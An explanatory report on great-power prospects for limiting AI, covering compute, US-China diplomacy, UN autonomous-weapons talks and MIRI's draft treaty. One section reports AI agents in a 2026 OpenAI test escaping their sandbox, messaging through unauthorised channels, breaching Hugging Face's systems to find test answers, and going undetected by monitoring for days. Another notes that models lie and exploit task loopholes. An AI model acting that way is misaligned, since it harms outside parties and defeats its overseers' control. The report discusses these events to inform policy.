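# Whether the great powers can agree to limit AI to benign, controlled uses

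## What it means to limit AI to benign, controlled uses

Limiting artificial intelligence (AI) to benign, controlled uses would mean holding states to two promises. They would use AI only for purposes that the other parties accept as harmless to them, such as medicine or civilian science, and they would keep their systems in the hands of people who can direct, limit and stop them. Agreement would matter most among the United States, China and Russia, which distrust one another and whose economies are becoming less interdependent. An agreement between them could range from an emergency telephone line to a ban with inspectors, and some forms are much more likely than others.

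### A technology with almost any use

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. The usual example is the nuclear reactor, which can power a city but also produces spent fuel containing plutonium that a state could use in a bomb.

A limit on AI is especially hard to define. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a Washington think tank's study of why some limits on weapons hold and others fail, likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to discrete weapons such as the submarine or the blinding laser. States could agree on "no gas" because everyone knew roughly what gas was, but a pledge of "no AI" would be closer to a late nineteenth-century pledge of no industrialisation. Much of what armies are likely to do with AI is also mundane, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. That kind of use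 makes an army more effective without being a weapon, so it is hard to say whether it should count as benign.

General-purpose models make it even harder to separate benign uses from harmful ones. The same model can summarise patient records for a hospital, search a power company's software for weaknesses, or sift drone footage for a targeting cell, the team in a military headquarters that chooses what to strike. The user needs to change only the instructions, the data and the tools connected to the model.

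### From chips to agents

AI systems are built with specialised chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Developers install the chips in large data centres and measure the resulting computing power, or compute, in chips or in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, divides the largest developers' compute into three uses: research, training and inference (running a finished model).

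To train an AI system, a developer feeds a program enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its output. Training the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, known as frontier AI, takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 24 times as many, but labels that estimate speculative.

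Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, which takes far less compute than training it. How a developer releases a model therefore strongly affects whether its use can be limited later. Some developers keep the weights and let customers send requests over the internet. This arrangement, called API access, lets the developer watch for misuse and cut customers off. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 45 were released with API access, and unrestricted open weights were the next most common form of release.

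The last link in the chain is the agent, a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Similarly, an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

### Where governments could apply a limit

Governments could limit which AI systems developers build, who may have them, and what the holders do with them.

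Past weapons agreements have included limits on building, access and use. According to CNAS, nonproliferation treaties try to keep the underlying technology away from states that lack it. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions don't restrict the technology but forbid making or stockpiling the weapons. Other treaties let states build a weapon but cap the number, and still others regulate only how armies use it in war. For AI, a limit on building might cap the compute used in one training run. A limit on access might require developers to guard model weights against theft, or it might take the form of export controls, which are government limits on foreigners buying or otherwise getting access to listed goods, software or services. A limit on use might forbid connecting any AI system to the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

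Inspectors can check a limit on building chips and data centres because these are physical and fairly easy to find, but such a limit restricts hospitals as well as military targeting units. A rule about how AI is used can exempt hospitals, but it is much harder to check because the same building full of the same chips could be serving either.

### Purpose and control

"Benign" describes the purpose of a use and "controlled" describes people's power over the system, so a system can be one without the other. A targeting system that officers can halt at any moment is controlled, but people in the country it targets would not call it benign. A research agent that looks for new antibiotics has a benign purpose, but it is uncontrolled if its operators cannot see what it is doing or switch it off.

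Rival powers often have conflicting interests in what AI is used for, and they will dispute what counts as benign. A government may regard AI that protects its missile sites as purely defensive, while its neighbour fears that the protection would make it easier for that government to attack. Theorists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another feel less safe. Agreement on control looks more promising because it is hard to see what any state would gain from losing command of its own systems. Even so, a government may accept weaker control in exchange for speed if it thinks its rivals are doing the same.

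In July 2026, AI agents escaped their developer's control in a project whose purpose few people would have objected to. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software, to decide what safeguards they would need. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had set up the tests to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents found ways out. They exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, divided up work, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were looking for answers to test problems, many of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. No human had told them to do this. VOA, the American state broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part.

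OpenAI could stop the agents and began to do so once its staff noticed the problem, but it was slow to detect it. Its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. The case may not be typical, since the models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Still, it happened at one of the best-equipped developers in the world, and the damaging details come from the company's own report.

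Failures of this kind can also cross borders. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government whose systems are breached this way may be unable to tell quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

### A scale of agreement

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on making, holding or using weapons. Some of these limits are set by treaty, but states have also restrained themselves through custom, non-binding documents and, occasionally, unwritten understandings. A CNAS study found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to whether it held. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, and fear that the enemy would reply in kind more often kept them to a limit. The same study calls arms control "the exception rather than the rule", so states can ordinarily be expected to compete without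 limits in any new military technology.

It helps to think of agreement on AI as a scale. Of the examples below, only the incident channel already exists.

| Degree of agreement | What each state promises | Example for AI | What the others need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | To uphold a principle | People should remain in control of AI in war | Little beyond public conduct |
| Crisis channel | To warn, and to answer when the other side calls | The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 | Whether the warnings are prompt and honest |
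| Ban on one use | To give up a single application and keep the technology | No autonomous weapons that target people | Whether the forbidden use is happening |
| Cap on capability | To stay under a ceiling, whatever the purpose | A maximum amount of compute for one training run | Where the large data centres are and what runs in them |
| Inspected regime | To accept a limit and let outsiders check it | Inspectors who count chips and examine training records | Enough access to sites and records to catch cheating |

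Shared statements and crisis channels are confidence-building measures. They lower the risk that one side misreads the other, without taking away any weapons. Every measure on the scale from the ban on one use downwards requires states to give something up, and each state will want to know whether the others have done the same. Checking this is called verification. It can involve inspectors, but many agreements have relied on satellites and spies. Under two of the big American-Soviet missile agreements, each side monitored the other by its own means. Several bans, including the one on blinding lasers, have no formal verification. The scale is only a rough ranking, because a narrow ban without inspectors may restrain states more than an inspected cap set too high.

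Safeguards are a form of verification for civilian technology that a treaty permits. Inspectors keep accounts of the technology and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. This guards against breakout, a fast move from permitted activity to a forbidden capability before others can respond. Breakout with missiles or uranium takes time because somebody has to build things. With AI, the forbidden part may be software, and CNAS points out that a state could update it after the inspectors leave. Verification is also risky for an honest state, because the openness that would reassure a rival may reveal where the state's own forces are weak.

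### The states that matter

A great power is, roughly, a state so strong that an agreement on world security means little without it. The main candidates here are the United States, China and Russia. The United States and China lead in frontier AI, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places them far ahead of everyone else. Russia is not among the leaders in frontier AI, but it belongs on the list because of its nuclear arsenal, its veto in the United Nations Security Council and its long history as the other party to American arms treaties.

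The United States and China are also unequal in AI. Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 30 from Chinese organisations and 5 from South Korean ones. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States that year and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026), although these figures exclude Chinese state spending.

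How far Chinese models trail American ones is disputed. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 points on a widely used index and the best Chinese one 47, after a change of method that had set the Chinese models back somewhat.

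Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) makes the gap look much smaller, with the top American model ahead by only 2.7% in March 2026. This need not contradict the estimates in months, since a small difference in score can take months to close, but it helps explain why some people in Washington are relaxed about the race and others are alarmed. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that over the past year evaluations kept showing China behind while commentators kept describing it as catching up. China also stays close partly by drawing on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lag of six to seven months would otherwise be 13 to 14.

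On balance, this concentration makes an agreement easier. Arms control is simpler when few states have to take part, and a deal between two governments would cover most activity at the frontier. Open weights reduce this advantage, because they let anyone with the necessary chips run models only months behind the frontier. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and five American companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. Any promise Washington makes about AI is therefore largely a promise about the conduct of private firms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could even exchange warnings, each would need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents.

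The United States and China are meanwhile drawing apart economically. This is an example of deglobalisation, the loosening of trade, investment and technology ties between countries, whether governments force it or companies choose it. In AI, the main tool has been American export controls on advanced chips. The US Department of Commerce has recently tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese firms, Tom's Hardware reports, and DeepSeek is moving its software from American chips to those of the Chinese company Huawei. The separation is still far from complete. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026.

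## What the United States, China and Russia have agreed and refused

By early December 2026 the United States, China and Russia had accepted no binding limit on AI, either with one another or through the United Nations. The United States and China had come closest. Their leaders had agreed that officials should discuss the technology's risks, that each side should warn the other of serious incidents and, in loose terms, that people should stay in charge of AI. Russia was not part of those arrangements. In November it joined the other two in a peace declaration that does not mention AI, and in the same week, with American help, it blocked the start of treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons.

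Unlike a treaty, a joint statement is not legally binding. Much of the American-Chinese record consists of readouts, which are weaker still because each is only one government's summary of a meeting. Two readouts of the same meeting often differ, so only the points that appear in both can safely count as agreed. As with past limits on weapons, a promise's legal status probably matters less than whether it is clear and whether each side could tell if the other broke it.

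### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to hold them six months earlier. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two delegations made no commitments and issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

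When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they went further and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It remains the clearest thing the two countries have said together about military AI, because it covers one specific decision and leaves it to humans. It is also narrow, since a government could let AI sort its radar data, judge whether a missile attack was under way and recommend a response, and still keep the promise so long as a person gave the final order. The statement has no legal force, and neither country could verify the other's compliance without seeing inside its nuclear command system, which neither would allow. It was probably easy to agree to, since neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine.

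Donald Trump, Biden's successor, visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit highlighted deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and reported that he and Xi had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also promised to support each other as hosts of two summits later that year, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen and the G20 in Miami. The visit seems to matter for AI mainly because it was the first of four meetings planned between the two men in a single year, and AI came up at the next two.

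### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The September agreement grew out of trade diplomacy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, focused on setting up a warning channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese side also made the talks public, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

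The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September. According to its three-sentence passage on AI, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed the substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on communications between their armed forces in a crisis. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters, also reports that both sides agreed to the dialogue, the November round and the channel.

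The two accounts use different names for the technology. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to replace the term AI with "super intelligence", or SI. China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026), and Reuters reported that Beijing had said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term. On 28 September, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the term AI across the American government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order presented the change as the start of an "era of super intelligence".

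The dispute over the name is mostly harmless, since officials on both sides evidently mean the same technology. But it could cause trouble in an emergency. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident with an ordinary model could claim it was not an "SI incident". It is more revealing that the two governments described the same summit differently within a day of its end, on a point that required no concession from either.

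A larger gap is that, as Berkowitz points out, nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to trigger a warning through the channel, or what a warning must contain. During the Hugging Face break-in in July, for example, it would have been hard to say when Washington should have called Beijing. A country may also never learn that the other side withheld a warning, unless the incident reaches its own computers.

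Trump and Xi also came to the summit with different attitudes. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to develop AI "for good" and always keep it under human control. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same. The summit produced a dialogue and a telephone line, which suited both leaders because neither country has to restrict anything.

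Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Comparing testing methods would be new, and it could help both countries even if they never agreed on a limit. But these were Bessent's expectations, and he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Nobody has announced that the warning channel is working, and *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it.

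### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, over China's objections. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. This may be their most important agreement on the subject, but its terms are also the hardest to establish.

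Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the commitment unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and a little later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that picks out a truck and attacks it. A rule about launching major operations would let a general order an offensive and leave the choice of every target to machines. Bessent did not define "major" or explain what counts as involvement, which could mean anything from weighing the evidence to pressing a button when a prompt appears.

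VOA notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account of the meeting contains a more general statement. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and to make sure it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper citing the official news agency, Xinhua. This statement covers every kind of AI and does not mention armies. Xi had used nearly the same wording in Washington in September.

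Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. His account fits Xi's public statements and what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, and leaders sometimes agree on things they prefer not to publish. But both sides have confirmed only the principle of human control. Bessent is the only source for its application to military decisions, and Beijing has not confirmed his account.

Trump gave another account of the result. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, back in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and that he told Fox News they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if Trump objects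 to rules made by international bodies but not to a bargain he strikes with Xi. That reading also fits how the United States behaved in Geneva the same week.

The American and Chinese armed forces are both moving towards more automation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an opponent. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments first specify which decisions must stay with people. In the United States, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June, one meant to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI and the other to protect soldiers' own skills,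 but Congress has passed neither. The new command and the Chinese programme do not break the Shenzhen understanding, because its promise to keep humans involved is vague enough to allow almost any weapon.

### Three presidents and four points

Trump and Xi met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on the same day. It was the first summit of the three countries' leaders in this format, and it would have been the obvious occasion for a shared sentence about AI. They issued a short declaration with four numbered points, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full:

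1. They committed themselves to reforming the United Nations so that it can respond better to global challenges.
2. They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
3. They stressed state consent and the immunity of state officials, and agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

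The declaration does not mention AI. Its point on nuclear weapons comes closest, but the three presidents did not extend it to human control over nuclear use, a principle the United States and China had already accepted between themselves. If a nuclear dialogue takes place, it could cover the role of AI in early warning and command. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* notes that the leaders set no date for the dialogue, and that China has always rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller. Putin said afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

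Russia is outside every arrangement on AI that the United States and China have made. The Korea Times reports that Trump discussed AI guardrails with Xi, but not that he raised them with Putin. Russia's absence may reflect its weak position in frontier AI, since Washington and Beijing have little reason to consult Moscow about models it cannot build. Leaving Russia out makes less sense for weapons, because it has a large nuclear force and plenty of experience with drones.

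### The November round and the G20 in Miami

The White House had promised another exchange under the dialogue by November. Whether it took place depends on whether the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen counts. The Korea Times took the promise to mean that meeting, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two leaders did discuss AI there. But press reports from Shenzhen mention no separate session between officials or experts, and neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor the Chinese account of the meeting gives a result from one. The work Bessent had promised in New York, such as comparing how each country tests its models, needs specialists and would not fit into a conversation between presidents.

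The next opportunity is the G20 summit, which the United States will host on 14 and 15 December at a Trump resort near Miami. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend, and that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026) reports that Trump does not expect Putin to attend. A second meeting of the three presidents is therefore unlikely.

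New technologies are one of the three main themes of the G20 summit in Miami, alongside deregulation and energy security, but neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a decision on AI for the meeting. By the summer, Washington had cut back the G20's agenda, and the summit was serving partly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet, according to Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. The two presidents also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. If AI comes up, a written version of the Shenzhen understanding would be a modest and useful request.

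### The talks on autonomous weapons

The United States, China and Russia all take part in United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons. These are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention's rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it.

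Members of the convention decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal fails if a single government objects. This applies to everything from a treaty's content to the agenda of a meeting. The rule gives the United States and Russia a reason to take part, since nobody can outvote them, but it also lets either of them block a proposal that the other 127 members support.

States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. They affirmed eleven guiding principles in 2019, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts a more concrete task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The experts made some headway on the definition, which is often the hardest part.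 In their working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), they provisionally accepted a description of lethal autonomous weapons close to the ordinary one, on the usual diplomatic condition that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a United Nations meeting. That same day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported doubts that the states would agree at all. The United States and Russia maintain that existing law is enough, according to bdnews24 (2026). They are right that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Supporters of a treaty answer that these duties assume someone can foresee what the weapon will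 do. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. Support had grown quickly since August, when Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a ban, counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. During the conference it counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

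*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold favours a treaty and the meetings were closed, so his account deserves some caution, but the news agencies' reports agree with it on the main events. Russia began by blocking the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening the draft text included alternative wordings in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. One replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

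On Friday night the supporters of a treaty gave way. They dropped the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later the text no longer included prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations.

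Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text through the week, but he names only Russia as objecting in the final hours. Public evidence does not show whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version or did not need to object because Russia was already doing so.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument and recommend its legal form. This is a small advance on their earlier task, which was only to list things that might go into one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, A News reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Løvold's judgment that either power can still veto binding rules is hard to dispute,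 because the consensus rule will apply again in 2028.

China's position lies between the two camps. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs regards the convention as the right forum and supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". China itself decides when that is, though its position sounds friendlier than that of the United States and Russia. It has also proposed a very narrow ban. Its 2022 working paper described unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, act without any human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that go beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all of these traits. China could sign such a ban and keep nearly everything it is likely to build, so it gives up little by supporting a treaty, while Russia and the United States take the blame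 for the delay.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Governments frustrated with the consensus rule can turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority but can only make recommendations. In 2025 the Assembly asked the convention's members to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had voted for earlier resolutions on autonomous weapons, voted against this one, as did Russia, and China abstained. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a stronger text, and according to the Red Cross, 163 of the UN's 193 member states supported its call to negotiate an instrument.

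A majority that large could start treaty talks outside the convention, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. States banned landmines in a similar way, and the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out of that treaty. They would probably stay out of this one too. A ban without them might make autonomous weapons less respectable and keep some smaller armies from buying them, but it would not limit the countries with the most capable AI.

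Late in 2025 the Assembly also voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. More than 110 states supported it, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote seems inconsistent with Biden's joint statement with Xi a year earlier, though a different administration cast it. Bessent's description of the Shenzhen talks suggests that Trump's government does not object to the principle of human control. It seems instead to resist accepting that principle from a UN majority, many of whose members want to abolish nuclear weapons.

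### Fewer signatures on military AI

Since 2023 a separate series of summits has tried to set voluntary principles for military AI, including uses the autonomous-weapons talks leave aside, such as logistics and intelligence. The summits began as an attempt to get round the deadlock in Geneva with texts mild enough for the major powers to sign. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, accepted a somewhat more specific document in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and both the United States and China declined. Russia has signed none of the three texts.

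Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a Chinese expert named Jin, who argues that military AI is too secret for anyone to verify a promise about it, and that each power fears its rivals would sign and then cheat. Jin also argues that both governments thought the declaration too general to deal with real dangers such as battlefield mistakes, and so saw little value in signing. The fear of cheating would be a stronger reason to refuse if the declaration were binding. A state that signs a list of voluntary principles gives up very little, even if its rivals ignore them, and both powers were willing to sign such a list three years earlier. Jin's explanation also leaves out politics. The American refusal followed a change of president and matches Trump's wider dislike of multilateral rules.

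The two governments have thus become less willing to sign shared texts on military AI at large meetings, but they talk to each other more. The table lists what each commitment amounted to at the start of December 2026.

| Commitment | Who accepted it | In writing? | Binding? | Could others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | United States, China | No joint text | No | Nothing to check |
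| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | United States, China | Yes, in each side's account | No | No |
| Dialogue on AI risks, September 2026 | United States, China | Yes, in each side's account | No | Partly: officials can see whether meetings happen |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Yes, but without details | No | Partly: a warning never sent may stay hidden |
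| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | No | No | No |
| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | United States, China, Russia | Yes, with nothing on AI | No | Nothing on AI to check |
| Work on an autonomous-weapons instrument until 2028 | Members of the weapons convention, including all three powers | Yes | No limit on weapons | Yes, as to the work itself |
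| Call to negotiate on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 states | Yes | No | Yes, by whether talks begin |
| Resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | More than 110 states; United States and Russia against | Yes | No | No |
| Military-AI summit texts | 2023: United States and China; 2024: United States; 2026: neither; Russia never | Yes | No | No |

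## The case for a broad limit with inspections

The most ambitious proposals would have rival states cap or forbid the most dangerous AI, permit the rest, and let inspectors check compliance. The September dialogue and incident channel fall far short of this. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that they include no verification or enforcement and so are not arms control. Supporters of a broad limit admit that it is a long way from these measures, but argue that governments could agree to one out of self-interest, without having to trust one another.

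### Why rivals might accept a common limit

The argument begins with harms that would reach every state, whoever caused them. One is the misuse of AI by people no government controls. Chinese and Western scientists who met in London in 2026 warned that, within a year, groups with very little technical skill would be capable of some cyberattacks that only states can manage now (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). They thought the misuse of biology would follow soon after.

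The other shared danger is loss of control. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, make this argument most fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They point out that developers train a model instead of writing its goals as lines of code, so nobody can say with certainty how it will act in a new situation. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called alignment. Today's models still sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. The researchers infer that developers are not on track to learn how to align a superintelligence, which is a much harder problem, before they build one. They think the result could be human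 extinction.

Experts disagree about how likely this is, but the argument holds even if the probability is modest. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The survey measured opinion rather than the risk itself. Still, governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

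No state can remove the danger by holding back alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If America and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, a developer in another country might catch up in a couple of years. Companies are in the same position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly believe a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

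If every state would suffer from a disaster that none can prevent alone, each gains from a limit that binds them all. But a government that kept to the limit while its rival cheated could end up worse off than if it had never signed, so it needs a way to check that its rival is complying. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust.

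This reasoning is strongest for loss of control, which would harm the country that built the system as well as its rivals. But it applies only if leaders believe they would lose control. A president who expects his own engineers to keep the system under control may see superintelligence as a decisive military advantage, and then the two powers' interests no longer align. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

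### The MIRI draft treaty

The MIRI researchers published a full treaty text with a commentary in November 2025. They call its numbers best guesses. Its central rule limits the compute used in training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while computing operations are fairly easy to count.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
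| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report with code and data; approved methods only; written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Ban, with possible exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ operations | Ban |

The ceiling on training compute is low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and Grok 4 nearly 500 times as much. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but the limit on further training would stop anyone from changing them much.

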